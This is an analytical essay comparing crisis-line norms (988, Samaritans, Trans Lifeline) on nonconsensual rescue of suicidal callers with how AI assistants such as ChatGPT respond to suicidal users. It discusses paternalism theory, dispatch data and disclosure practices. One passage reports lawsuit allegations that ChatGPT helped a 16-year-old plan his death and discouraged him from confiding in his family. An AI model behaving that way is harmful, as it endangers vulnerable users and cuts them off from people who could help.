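# Crisis-line norms and rescue without consent as models for AI assistants

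## Why suicide prevention is a test case for protective influence

A good deal of suicide prevention consists of talk, whether with clinicians, volunteers, friends or police officers. Crisis lines are phone, text or chat services where trained people answer those in distress or thinking of suicide. Most contacts involve only conversation, but in a few, the counselor sends an ambulance or the police to someone who has not agreed to it. Over some seventy years, the people who run these services have developed norms for how to ask about suicide, how to talk about it without prompting imitation, when to accept a refusal of help, and when to send help without consent. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now take part in the same kind of conversation, and the companies that build them have to decide which of these norms to adopt.

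Anyone thinking about suicide or worried about someone else can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The directory Find a Helpline lists services in other countries.

Companies design AI assistants to do what their users want, within limits, but a user may currently want to die. An assistant that served this wish would help to bring about a death, while one that resisted it would be acting on its designers' view of what is good for the user, against the user's own view. Resisting the wish is a form of protective influence, which here means any attempt to change a person's behavior for their own safety, from a question to a forced intervention.

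People accept protective influence more readily in suicide prevention than anywhere else, even when it overrides what an adult says they want. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) treat preventing suicide as a more widely shared goal than promoting well-being in general. But there is little agreement beyond the goal itself. They find that the AI industry lacks consensus on questions such as how to recognize suicidal thoughts, what an appropriate reply is, and when to bring in a human.

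This lopsided acceptance makes suicide a good test case. If an assistant should not go beyond persuasion when a user's life is at risk, it is hard to see what would justify going further with a user who gambles or neglects their diet. The reverse inference is much weaker. Death is irreversible and the wish to die often passes, so accepting forced rescue for those reasons does not commit someone to accepting forced intervention in gambling.

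### The steps of protective influence

It helps to set out the forms of protective influence in order, roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

1. Ask. A helper asks in plain words whether the person is thinking about suicide. The person is free not to answer.
2. Listen. The helper stays and lets the person talk, without arguing.
3. Persuade. The helper tries to change the person's mind, either about acting now or about accepting help.
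4. Refer. The helper tells the person about a crisis line, a doctor or some other source of help. In a "warm handoff" the helper makes the connection personally and does not only pass on a name or number.
5. Alert a chosen person. The helper contacts someone whom the person picked in advance for this purpose.
6. Send help without consent. The helper sends emergency services to a person who has not agreed to it. Crisis lines call this active rescue or involuntary emergency intervention; nonconsensual rescue is the plainer term.

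Saltz and Leibowicz describe a widely taught method called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer", which trains members of the public as "gatekeepers" who ask people about suicide and steer them toward care. One person they consulted wondered whether a chatbot might be a gatekeeper rather than an emergency service.

The order is not perfect. Asking comes before listening mostly because a helper who never asks may never hear about suicide, not because a question is gentler than silence. Giving someone a phone number, by itself, also puts less pressure on them than arguing with them does. Referral still comes later in the order because it moves the person toward an organization with powers that the first helper may lack. A crisis line, for example, can ultimately send the police.

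There is a sharper break between referring someone and alerting a chosen contact. Up to that point, the person decides what anyone else learns. A helper who alerts a contact shares information outside the conversation, perhaps over the person's objection at that moment, and one who sends emergency services may bring strangers with legal powers to the person's door. Crisis lines treat sending emergency services as exceptional. The 988 Lifeline, the US national network of more than 200 local crisis centers, recommends it only when harm is imminent or under way and the counselor cannot agree on a less invasive plan with the person. Fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services, and the caller consents in over half of those dispatches, so fewer than 1% of calls lead to rescue without consent.

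### Soft and hard paternalism

Philosophers call part of this range paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the sole reason for it is that person's own good. Asking and listening do not interfere with anyone's liberty in the ordinary sense, and honest persuasion probably does not either. Sending help against someone's will meets all three conditions. Alerting a chosen contact is harder to classify, because the person consented earlier but may object later. Even simple cases can be hard to classify. In one of the entry's examples, a wife puts something dangerous out of reach of her husband, who may be suicidal, and the entry leaves open whether she has limited his liberty at all.

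The standard example for deciding when paternalism is justified comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), reprinted in *Paternalism*, a Pomona College course handout. A man is about to step onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since "liberty consists in doing what one desires", and the man does not desire to fall. Mill added a less often quoted restriction that if harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reasons for crossing justify the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him. The restriction does not apply if he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect properly.

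Mill permits seizing the man on the assumption that he does not want to fall. That assumption is right for nearly everyone who walks toward a broken bridge, but with suicide it is in doubt. A soft paternalist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the view, would hold the man back long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge and is acting voluntarily. If he does know and still means to go on, the soft paternalist no longer has a reason to hold him. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him anyway.

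Mill's restriction also makes the example harder to apply to a crisis line. Counselors hardly ever know that harm is certain. They face a danger of unknown size, and in such cases Mill would have us only warn the person. His exception for people who cannot reflect properly does permit intervention, and many people in a suicidal crisis may fall under it. The case for intervening therefore depends almost entirely on how one tells whether a choice is voluntary.

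Mill had only sketched the conditions that make a choice a person's own. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed them into a test in *Harm to Self* (1986). Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, under this test, preventing harm to oneself is always a good reason for the criminal law to prohibit conduct that is less than "substantially voluntary", but it is not a reason to prohibit conduct that is voluntary enough, because a competent adult is sovereign over their own life. Feinberg also held that the graver and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice has to be before others must respect it. Death is irreversible, so a soft paternalist like Feinberg can set a very high standard of voluntariness before accepting that someone has really chosen it.

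There is an old worry that someone who asks that much is no longer a soft paternalist. If a helper treats the wish to die as sufficient proof that the person is not choosing voluntarily, no one who wishes to die could ever count as choosing voluntarily, and the helper would be doing just what a hard paternalist does while denying it. To avoid this, a soft paternalist needs some sign of impaired choice other than the choice itself, such as intoxication or acute psychosis, and has to be prepared not to find one.

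Another argument reaches a similar conclusion and is probably closer to how most people think about the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a contractualist argument, which justifies a rule if everyone it binds would agree to it with suitable knowledge and motives. Because we know that any of us may become depressed, we might all agree in advance to brief interventions against suicide, meant to find out whether depression is involved and to try to treat it. This explains fairly well why forced rescue seems more acceptable here than elsewhere, but it supports only brief interventions that lead to an assessment and some attempt at treatment. The agreement also would not cover a rescue that did the person serious harm.

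Feinberg was writing about the criminal law, and an AI company, unlike a state, cannot lawfully detain anyone. But it can pass information to people who can, and philosophers who think institutions and individuals can be paternalistic would ask the same questions about it.

### From one telephone to a national number

The British charity Samaritans began on 2 November 1953, when a London vicar named Chad Varah answered the first call to a helpline for people contemplating suicide. Varah described the service as "a man willing to listen, with a base and an emergency telephone". According to Samaritans' *70 years of listening*, it was first called "999 for the suicidal", after the British emergency number, until a newspaper article coined the phrase "Telephone Good Samaritan". Volunteers joined within months. The charity now has about 200 branches and has answered more than 134 million calls.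 Although its first name suggested an emergency service, the volunteers offered confidential listening without judgment, which is near the mild end of the steps above.

American crisis lines had more clinical origins. In 1958 the psychologists Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow and the psychiatrist Robert Litman opened the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, which both studied suicide and worked with people at risk. Its staff tried to rate how likely a caller was to attempt suicide. Local lines spread across the United States in the following decades, each with its own number and practices. In 2005 the federal government began funding a national line that routed callers from a single toll-free number to local centers, and in July 2022 988 replaced that number for most purposes. The national network made it possible to set common rules, including a policy on when counselors should send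 emergency services. American practice came to combine Varah's willingness to listen with a duty to assess danger and sometimes to act on it.

### How the question reached AI assistants

Nobody planned for AI assistants to have these conversations, but people who used them for homework or cooking also told them how they felt, sometimes before or instead of telling anyone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Her case shows that an assistant may be the only one to receive such a disclosure, although one death cannot show what a different reply would have changed. A friend or counselor in that position would recognize that they had some responsibility.

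The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, about one in 670, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first estimate came to about 1.2 million people a week, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported. For comparison, Samaritans' 134 million calls over seventy years average roughly 37,000 a week, and not all of those callers were suicidal.

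By December 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users. If the rate had held, that would mean 1.8 million a week, but this projection applies a rate more than a year old to a larger and probably different set of users. The user count is also imprecise. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites OpenAI's acknowledgment that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

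The 0.15% also needs careful reading because it measures what people typed, as classified by OpenAI's detection system under OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI calls it an initial analysis that may change materially. To catch most of the real cases, the system has to tolerate some false alarms, and when real cases are this rare, even a slightly oversensitive system could inflate the estimate considerably. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a disease and that a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, it will flag 99 of the 100 who are sick, along with nearly 10,000 who are well. The estimate could also be too low, because users who hint at suicide without saying so would fall outside the explicit category.

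Unless the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, thousands of people every week tell a single product, ChatGPT, that they may be planning to end their lives, and it will reply in some way. Even a perfect count of these conversations would not show how many people attempted suicide or were about to, or whether talking to ChatGPT left them better or worse off. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may return week after week.

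OpenAI has already had to choose among the steps. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it said that it trained ChatGPT to respond with empathy and to refer users to 988, Samaritans or an international directory, depending on their location. It said that it might report imminent threats to other people to law enforcement, but that it was not reporting cases of self-harm because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. In 2026 it went one step further by letting adult users name someone for it to alert if a conversation points to a serious risk of self-harm (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*). Other companies could reasonably choose differently, and expert opinion does not settle the matter. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether particular replies on suicide and other mental health topics were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

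## The case for rescue without consent as a last resort

Crisis lines that send help without consent present it as a last resort, not as a good way to treat suicidal people. They say it is for cases where a counselor has tried everything gentler and still believes the person is about to die. The most detailed working version of this position is the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (988 Lifeline, 2024), a short set of rules that every center in the network has to follow. A company that wanted its AI assistant to do something similar would probably start from these rules.

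### What the 988 policy requires

Counselors must ask about suicide in every conversation, whatever the person's stated reason for getting in touch. A companion document, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* (2024), sets two questions: whether the person has had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have taken any action to harm themselves today. Counselors may use their own words, but they should ask within about five minutes or five to seven messages, because there may be no time for a longer talk if someone has already acted.

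If the person has had thoughts of suicide, the counselor carries out a safety assessment, which covers their desire to die, their intent and capability to act, and "buffers", the things that hold them back, such as ties to other people. The counselor listens to the person's account, asks about what is missing from it, and works with them on a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make their surroundings safer. Most conversations go no further.

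Stricter rules apply if the counselor finds that a suicide attempt is in progress or judges that the person is at imminent risk. The 988 Lifeline defines imminent risk as a "close temporal connection", in the staff's judgment, between the person's current state and actions that could lead to suicide. The danger must oblige staff to act urgently because the person is otherwise likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon. Staff may judge the risk imminent if the person, or someone calling about them, reports that the person both wants and intends to die, and the person is capable of acting on that intent.

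The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the network's predecessor, borrowed the phrase "close temporal connection" from Australia's civil aviation regulator, according to its *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010). Its committee did not want to set a limit in hours, because counselors might then play down a danger that fell outside it. The committee thought that a woman who says she will end her life on her birthday later that week might be at imminent risk, even if she was safe for the next day. The current definition is narrower. It adds that the time frame must be "very short", which makes her case doubtful, but it still depends on what a counselor believes.

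Once a counselor judges the risk to be imminent, the 988 Lifeline requires them to look for the least invasive intervention that can keep the person safe, and to involve the person in choosing it. They might agree on a safety plan, bring in a friend or relative, or arrange a visit from a mobile crisis team, which usually consists of mental health workers. Centers must know the local alternatives before they call 911. A counselor may ask for police, firefighters or paramedics against a person's wishes only if the person remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress. In either case, the counselor must make the request, with or without consent.

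Finding the person can be difficult because 988 callers don't have to give their names and counselors cannot see exactly where they are. According to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*, counselors can in rare situations ask a 911 dispatcher to try to locate the call.

The policy requires that a supervisor, not just a colleague of the same rank, be available at all hours. Ideally, the supervisor approves the request for help before the counselor makes it. The center must then try to confirm that responders reached the person, for instance by having the counselor stay on the line until they arrive. This rule matters because responders may not follow through. In 2010, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline cited data from one New York center showing that responders did not see or transport nearly a third of the callers for whom the center had requested help.

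A supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. The 988 Lifeline review form covers whether staff exhausted the other options and sought consent. It also prompts staff to find out whether the person had a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document stating how someone wants to be treated in a future crisis. According to the guide, accountability is essential when "an individual's right to choose is taken away".

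The 2024 policy was due for review by 27 May 2026, but no newer version appears to have replaced it as of December 2026. A late review would not be unusual, since the previous version, 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), was due for review in December 2023 and the network revised it six months later. In August 2025 the network was still holding new centers to the 2024 text, according to 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025). Open Minds' *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health* (2026) reports that the federal government has kept the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health as 988's administrator for another five years.

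### How the duty arose

The duty to send help grew out of an evaluation in which researchers heard centers fail to send it. In 2003 and 2004, a team led by the psychologist Brian Mishara listened silently to 2,611 calls on an earlier national network. In *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention*, Mishara and colleagues (2007) found that helpers at 14 centers did not systematically assess suicide risk. The centers' accreditation already required a policy of intervening when a life was in danger.

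The researchers first classified more than 180 calls as attempts in progress, then kept only the 33 about which they had no reasonable doubt. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline later broke down those 33 calls. In six, the center sent emergency services. In eight, the callers changed their minds and stopped. In nine, the callers refused help, and the helpers seem to have accepted the refusal. In the other ten, the helpers neither sent help nor tried to get the caller to stop. One caller grew more and more incoherent over an hour and then went silent. The helper, who did not seem to understand the danger, told her to call back later and hung up.

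The researchers unexpectedly heard two callers who might have died with no one trying to save them. They then asked their ethics committee to let them break confidentiality and contact emergency services themselves.

Not all of the 27 calls without a dispatch are cases for rescue without consent. Eight of the callers stopped of their own accord or because someone talked to them. In another ten calls, the helper had not tried persuasion, which might have worked. A rule about overriding refusals applies most directly to the remaining nine callers, who refused. The researchers did not learn what happened to anyone after the call, so they could not say how many people a dispatch would have saved.

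Joiner and colleagues (2007) describe 159 monitored calls in which the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a method. Helpers asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already under way. This partly explains why 988 counselors now have to ask everyone whether they have harmed themselves that day.

A separate evaluation, by the psychiatric epidemiologist Madelyn Gould and colleagues, followed 88 callers who had taken some action to kill themselves just before calling. Centers sent no emergency services to 54 of them, although some of the 54 may not have been in much physical danger. In January 2008, the network's committees approved a common policy requiring centers to send help to people at imminent risk who did not want it. When staff surveyed the centers before the policy took effect, 99% reported that they already did this.

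### The reasons for acting without consent

988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) sets out the network's current defense, which relies heavily on ambivalence. Research suggests that suicidal people typically remain torn about dying until they are out of danger or dead. The network thinks that calling a suicide-prevention service is itself a sign of ambivalence, since it suggests that part of the person wants to be stopped.

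The network also argues that people in a suicidal crisis may not be able to judge their situation well. Distress can cause cognitive constriction, a narrowing of thought in which the person sees dying as the only way to relieve their pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs can impair judgment further. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline added in 2010 that treatment can relieve this narrowing, so the person may later see other options.

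The 2010 paper also cited an estimate of 28 suicide attempts for every suicide in the United States as evidence of ambivalence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people survive attempts for many reasons, including rescue by someone else, and one person may make several attempts.

Rescue without consent can also be defended because death is final and many crises pass. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, a report for Vibrant, cites research suggesting that the risk of suicide can change from one minute to the next. If so, keeping someone alive for a night might be enough for the danger to subside. Even if a mistaken rescue does real harm, the person can still decide what to do with their life. But the psychiatrist Robert Simon, whose work Drapeau discusses, concluded from the same variability that predicting imminent suicide is an illusion. Anyone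 who defends rescue because crises are short has to accept that they are also hard to foresee.

Another argument for rescue is that the person contacted the service. The committee behind the 2010 policy thought that someone who calls a service with a clear mission of preventing suicide at least implicitly agrees that the service is responsible for their safety, and that what to do next becomes a shared decision. An accreditation manual quoted on the website Speaking of Suicide (2022) more bluntly calls rescue "a response to a cry for help".

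Another of the committee's reasons was the harm to the people left behind. It cited research that relatives bereaved by suicide have twice the usual risk of suicide themselves. The network's 2024 defense does not list this reason. In it, the network concedes to critics that police encounters can be traumatic and sometimes deadly, that a hospital bill can make a person's troubles worse, and that the experience may put people off seeking help again. The network argues that the reasons for preventing a death still stand despite these harms. Those reasons are most persuasive when someone is already injured. Drapeau told CBS News that a person who attempts suicide during a call and is hurt needs a response, so he doubted that involuntary interventions could be abolished completely.

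### Whether this is soft paternalism

A soft paternalist needs evidence beyond the wish to die itself that a caller's choice is impaired. A caller too drunk or psychotic to follow the conversation is in much the same position as Mill's delirious man, and sending them help can be justified without hard paternalism.

Cognitive constriction is less clear. If a counselor notices that a caller cannot hold in mind any alternative to dying, even one they discussed a minute ago, that is evidence about this particular caller. But if the counselor infers constriction only from the fact that the caller is suicidal, the argument is circular. The network claims only that distress *can* impair thinking. The American Association of Suicidology went further in an older accreditation standard, which the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline quotes. The association declared that people in a suicidal crisis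 do not think rationally, a claim no caller could rebut, and that anyone who is suicidal deserves "aggressive intervention".

People marry and emigrate with serious doubts, and we do not usually think this ambivalence makes their choices involuntary. A soft paternalist can reply that, as Feinberg held, the standard for voluntariness rises with the stakes, so doubts that would not matter in choosing a job might matter a great deal in choosing to die. I think most readers would find this reply plausible, but it supports holding someone back only while the choice remains unsettled.

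The argument from contact holds that calling 988 implies consent to rescue, in which case rescue would not be paternalistic at all. But it is hard to attribute implied consent to someone who refuses out loud or never knew the policy. The argument also does not cover people who never called, because friends, relatives and strangers contact 988 about others. According to Drapeau, 163 centers counted 4,649 such calls as imminent risk over six months of 2021, and reported 1,316 involuntary dispatches on third-party calls and 744 voluntary ones.

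The policy requires a counselor to send help if someone at imminent risk is "unwilling and/or unable" to act for their own safety, whether or not the person is competent. Inability fits soft paternalism well, but unwillingness alone does not. A lucid person who has thought about dying for years and calmly declines every offer of help meets the condition just as a delirious person does.

The best soft-paternalist defense is that a counselor who has only minutes on the phone and doesn't know the callers' history cannot tell these two people apart. The counselor may therefore do what a bystander may do at Mill's bridge, and have the person held back long enough for someone to find out whether the choice is voluntary. This is a good argument, but it justifies a dispatch only as a way of getting the person assessed. It does not justify a police visit that ends without an assessment, or detaining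 someone after doctors have found the choice to be voluntary.

### How often counselors send help

The usual figure, that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, includes callers who asked for or agreed to an ambulance. It is also a share of all calls, and most callers are not about to attempt suicide. In the largest data set in Drapeau's report, centers answered nearly two million calls between October 2019 and September 2023 and recorded 16,402 involuntary dispatches. That is a small share of all calls, but it would be a larger share of calls from people about to attempt suicide.

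| Compared with | Number | Involuntary dispatches as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All answered calls | 1,968,317 | 0.8% |
| Calls at imminent risk | 66,209 | 24.8% |
| All dispatches | 38,759 | 42.3% |
| Dispatches in which responders located the person | 33,181 | 49.4% |

In the remaining 5,578 dispatches, responders could not find the person, and the centers did not record whether the person had agreed. If none of these people had agreed, involuntary dispatches would make up 1.1% of all calls.

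For someone who wants to talk about a divorce and has no thought of suicide, even 0.8% probably overstates the risk. The one-in-four figure is more relevant to someone who plans to tell the counselor that they intend to die tonight. The network wrote the policy for people in that situation, and reassuring them with the figure for all callers would be misleading.

The one-in-four figure is a rough estimate. Centers reported dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may have gone to people they hadn't counted as being at imminent risk. It is also unclear whether centers counted callers whose risk fell during the conversation. If they left out many of these callers, the true dispatch rate for people who begin a call at imminent risk would be lower. The number of centers reporting fell from a peak of 92 to 20 by the end of the period, and how often centers send help varies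 widely across the network.

A smaller study avoids some of these problems. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, had 132 helpers at eight centers fill in a form after every call in which they thought at any point that the caller was at imminent risk. The forms covered 491 calls in 2012. Helpers sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6% of these calls, almost the same share as in the national data, and with the caller's agreement on another 19.1%. On 39.1% of the calls, they judged that the risk had fallen enough to make a rescue unnecessary.

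That last result supports the case for rescue because it suggests that an acute crisis can ease within a single conversation. It also suggests that conversation is often enough without rescue. In Gould's earlier evaluation, 44 callers volunteered that the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves, and only two had received emergency services.

The 2016 study also gives some idea of whether practice changed after Mishara's findings. According to Drapeau's summary, emergency services went out in 76.8% of cases where an attempt was in progress, compared with 18.2% in the monitored calls a decade earlier. The new policy probably contributed to the difference, but the two figures come from different methods. Mishara's team listened to the calls, while Gould and colleagues relied on helpers' reports of their own work, and the helpers knew the policy they were supposed to follow.

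Involuntary dispatches follow only a small share of 988 calls, but the service is large enough that they still affect many people. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) counts 15.8 million calls to 988 between July 2022 and March 2026. If 0.8% of them led to an involuntary dispatch, that would be about 130,000 dispatches, or nearly a hundred a day. This is likely an overestimate, because some calls go unanswered.

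### A similar duty for AI companies

Mishara's researchers had agreed only to listen, but after hearing callers in danger and seeing nobody act, they no longer thought they could stay silent. Much the same argument supports a duty on AI companies. If a user plainly says they intend to die and the company's software recognizes this, the company has information that could save a life and that perhaps no one else has.

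The woman in the NPR report who confided only in ChatGPT was Sophie Rottenberg. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about her death in the *New York Times* in August 2025. The chatbot had urged Rottenberg to reach out to other people. Reiley asked whether it should also have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could intervene, as a human therapist might have. She also wondered whether her daughter had kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist because she feared being reported. If so, she might also have kept them from a chatbot with the same duty.

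The lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. Among other things, they asked the court to make OpenAI notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use. No court had ruled on the allegations by then.

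These allegations concern both what ChatGPT said and what OpenAI failed to do, but only the second complaint supports a duty to bring in other people. If an assistant encourages a suicidal user, the obvious remedy is to stop it from doing so, whether or not it can also call for help. Adam Raine's age matters too, because Mill's restriction on interfering never applied to children, and one can favor alerting a minor's parents without favoring sending the police to an adult. Rottenberg's case is the better test of rescue without consent because she was an adult.

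OpenAI says it does not report self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. A defender of a duty to report can point out that crisis lines promise privacy too. The 988 Lifeline tells its centers not to share identifying information outside the network without consent, but requires counselors to do so when they believe a life depends on it. A company that copied only this exception would leave out most of the policy, which also requires a trained person to talk to the caller, try to reach an agreement, consult a supervisor, check that help arrived and answer for the decision afterward. A comparable duty for AI companies would presumably need people to do the same once software had flagged a conversation.

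One of the network's reasons, the implicit understanding that a suicide-prevention service will keep people safe, does not apply to someone who opens a general-purpose assistant. A defender of rescue without consent has to rely on ambivalence, impaired judgment and the finality of death, which do not depend on whom the person is talking to. Telling an assistant about suicidal thoughts may be a way of reaching out, but some people may choose an assistant precisely because they expect it to tell no one.

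## The case against any intervention without consent

Callers to Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line run by and for trans people, often ask whether the operator will call someone if they say how they are feeling. The answer is generally no. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists only three circumstances in which operators call the authorities: the caller asks them to, someone else faces a credible threat, or the law on child abuse and neglect requires it. If only an adult caller is in danger, the operator may listen, plead and offer to call an ambulance, but may not call one if the caller refuses, even if the operator believes the caller will die that night.

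### Trans Lifeline's reasons

Some of the reasons concern trans callers in particular. Police and hospitals may mistreat them, and responders at the door can reveal to a young caller's family that the caller is trans, which leads some families to throw the caller out. A poor caller can lose their housing because of an ambulance bill, and a record of involuntary commitment can make it harder to get gender-affirming treatment later. Trans Lifeline points out that mistreatment by people in authority, lack of money and being unable to transition are also among the causes of suicidal thoughts in trans people, and concludes that a forced rescue could increase the risk of suicide. This is plausible, but Trans Lifeline infers it from the overlap between these causes and the harms of rescue rather than from following callers over time.

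Another reason concerns callers in no immediate danger. Many have told Trans Lifeline that they would not talk about anything, even walking the dog, without an assurance that nobody would call the authorities. Once they have it, they sometimes go on to harder subjects. The rule is absolute, rather than a very high threshold for intervening, because a caller cannot know in advance whether a counselor will consider them an exception. A promise that excludes the most dangerous cases therefore does little to reassure the people who most need to talk.

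Trans Lifeline believes its approach works better than one that includes forced rescue, but it gives no figures on outcomes. It cites its own 2015 survey of about 800 trans people. Roughly a quarter had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call, and a fifth had been held involuntarily in psychiatric care. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, so the first figure probably includes calls that other people made about them.

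The rule also means that some people die who would probably have been glad of a rescue. Nine of the callers whom Mishara's team heard during suicide attempts refused help, and a Trans Lifeline operator who could not persuade them would have had to accept that. A defender of the rule can argue that these callers had a right to refuse, or that more people are saved because the promise gets them to talk than die because of it. Evidence could refute the second argument but has little bearing on the first.

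### *The Problem with 988*

The most detailed critique of the 988 network is *The Problem with 988*, an advocacy report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) that Trans Lifeline helped to fund. In the subtitle, they accuse 988 of violating consent, and they want hotlines to stop nonconsensual interventions, suicide risk assessments and all collaboration with police.

Leigh and colleagues surveyed 210 adults who had been through a mental health crisis or serious distress in the previous five years, and interviewed 26 people who had used hotlines. They wanted at least half the sample to be people of color and at least half to have turned to a hotline. The first round of the survey offered a $40 gift card and spread partly through social media. It drew many fraudulent responses, so the team discarded 171 responses and kept 124. For the second round, they approached only networks they already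 knew and accepted only people of color, which added 86 responses. Just over half of the final sample were trans.

The percentages therefore describe people reached through the researchers' networks, not 988 callers in general. The survey also asked about crisis hotlines of any kind, and since it began four months after 988 opened, many of the reported experiences must predate 988.

Of the 86 respondents who got through to a hotline, 55 found it helpful and 18 found it unhelpful. Emergency responders became involved in 17 cases. Eleven of those 17 respondents had consented, five had not, and one was unsure, so the survey provides very little direct evidence about nonconsensual rescue. Eleven of the 17 rated the emergency response as at least somewhat helpful and 12 rated it as at least somewhat harmful, so at least six thought it was both.

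The interviews are more informative about how the possibility of rescue changes a conversation. One participant always begins by denying that they are a danger to themselves, even when actively suicidal, and then tries to convey just enough danger for the operator to take the call seriously. This is a problem for counselors, who depend on honest answers to judge imminent risk, although 26 interviews cannot show how common it is.

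Leigh and colleagues also dispute 988's claim that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. They cite a survey of state mental health systems in which crisis centers sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls, though the median state reported 2%. The survey doesn't show that 988's figure is wrong, because it included centers outside 988, didn't separate dispatches with consent from those without, and gave every state equal weight.

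Their complaint about secrecy is stronger. In July 2022, they first asked the federal agency that oversees 988 for data on emergency interventions, and its reply two years later contained none. Vibrant, which runs the network, did not complete their data request either. Drapeau's report for Vibrant includes counts of involuntary dispatches, but from a minority of centers.

### What callers know about being located

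988 advertises itself as confidential. Leigh and colleagues object that many callers do not realize that a counselor can start a search for them.

To start a rescue without consent, the counselor gives 911 the caller's phone number or, for online chats, the user's IP address. The 911 center can then use an emergency procedure to ask the phone company for the caller's location, which requires police approval in most states. The company can activate the phone's location sensing even if the owner has turned it off. According to Leigh and colleagues, the process can take from 15 minutes to several hours, and the caller may not find out until responders arrive.

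Public information about 988 can be accurate and still omit that counselors may involve emergency services without a caller's consent. In its *988 Frequently Asked Questions*, Nebraska's health department tells residents that 988 doesn't use geolocation and that "counselors cannot access your location unless you tell them". A reader could reasonably conclude that nobody will be able to find them. The local news outlet We Are Iowa adds that counselors pass a caller's information to emergency services if the caller is at imminent risk and will not or cannot share their location.

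The network's terms have improved since Leigh and colleagues criticized them. The older terms for chat and text promised that no information would go to any third party, then reserved the right to disclose it to the authorities. 988 Lifeline's *Terms of Service*, updated in August 2026, tells people that they may have no choice about receiving help if a counselor sees an urgent physical threat. It also says that counselors may give identifying information to 911 or the police without the person's permission, and that the person may receive a bill for an ambulance or hospital stay. In a separate statement, 988 Lifeline explains that "confidential" does not mean "anonymous". Neither page explains that 911 can get a caller's location from the phone company.

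The remaining complaint is mostly about timing. 988 Lifeline treats anyone who makes contact as having agreed to its terms. It undertakes to present a link to them each time, but few people phoning in a crisis are likely to read them first. 988 Lifeline already tells callers in a greeting that it may monitor or record the call, and adding a sentence about emergency services would not take much longer. In the survey by Leigh and colleagues, 70% of respondents thought that hotlines should always be open about their use of emergency responders, and 62% thought that callers should always be able to opt out of being located.

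If 988 told every caller at the start that it may send rescuers without consent, it would have a stronger argument that callers implicitly agree to be rescued, but some callers might become more guarded. Trans Lifeline avoids this dilemma because explaining its policy in full reassures callers.

### Samaritans and the capacity to decide

Samaritans long held that only the caller has the authority to decide about their own life, including whether to end it. It still tells callers "You are the expert on your own life", but it no longer leaves every decision to them.

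Samaritans' *Contact a Samaritan* lists eight exceptions to confidentiality, most of which concern matters such as court orders, terrorism and abuse of volunteers. The exception that bears most directly on suicide allows volunteers to call an ambulance for a caller who "appears to be incapable of making rational decisions". In its safeguarding advice, Samaritans gives the examples of an adult who does not understand the risks, cannot remember their situation, or loses consciousness during the call. It treats all children as potentially needing this protection. Another exception covers an "adult at risk", but Watts (2023), in *Learn about our Safeguarding Policy*, defines this as someone whose care and support needs leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse, so being suicidal is not enough to qualify.

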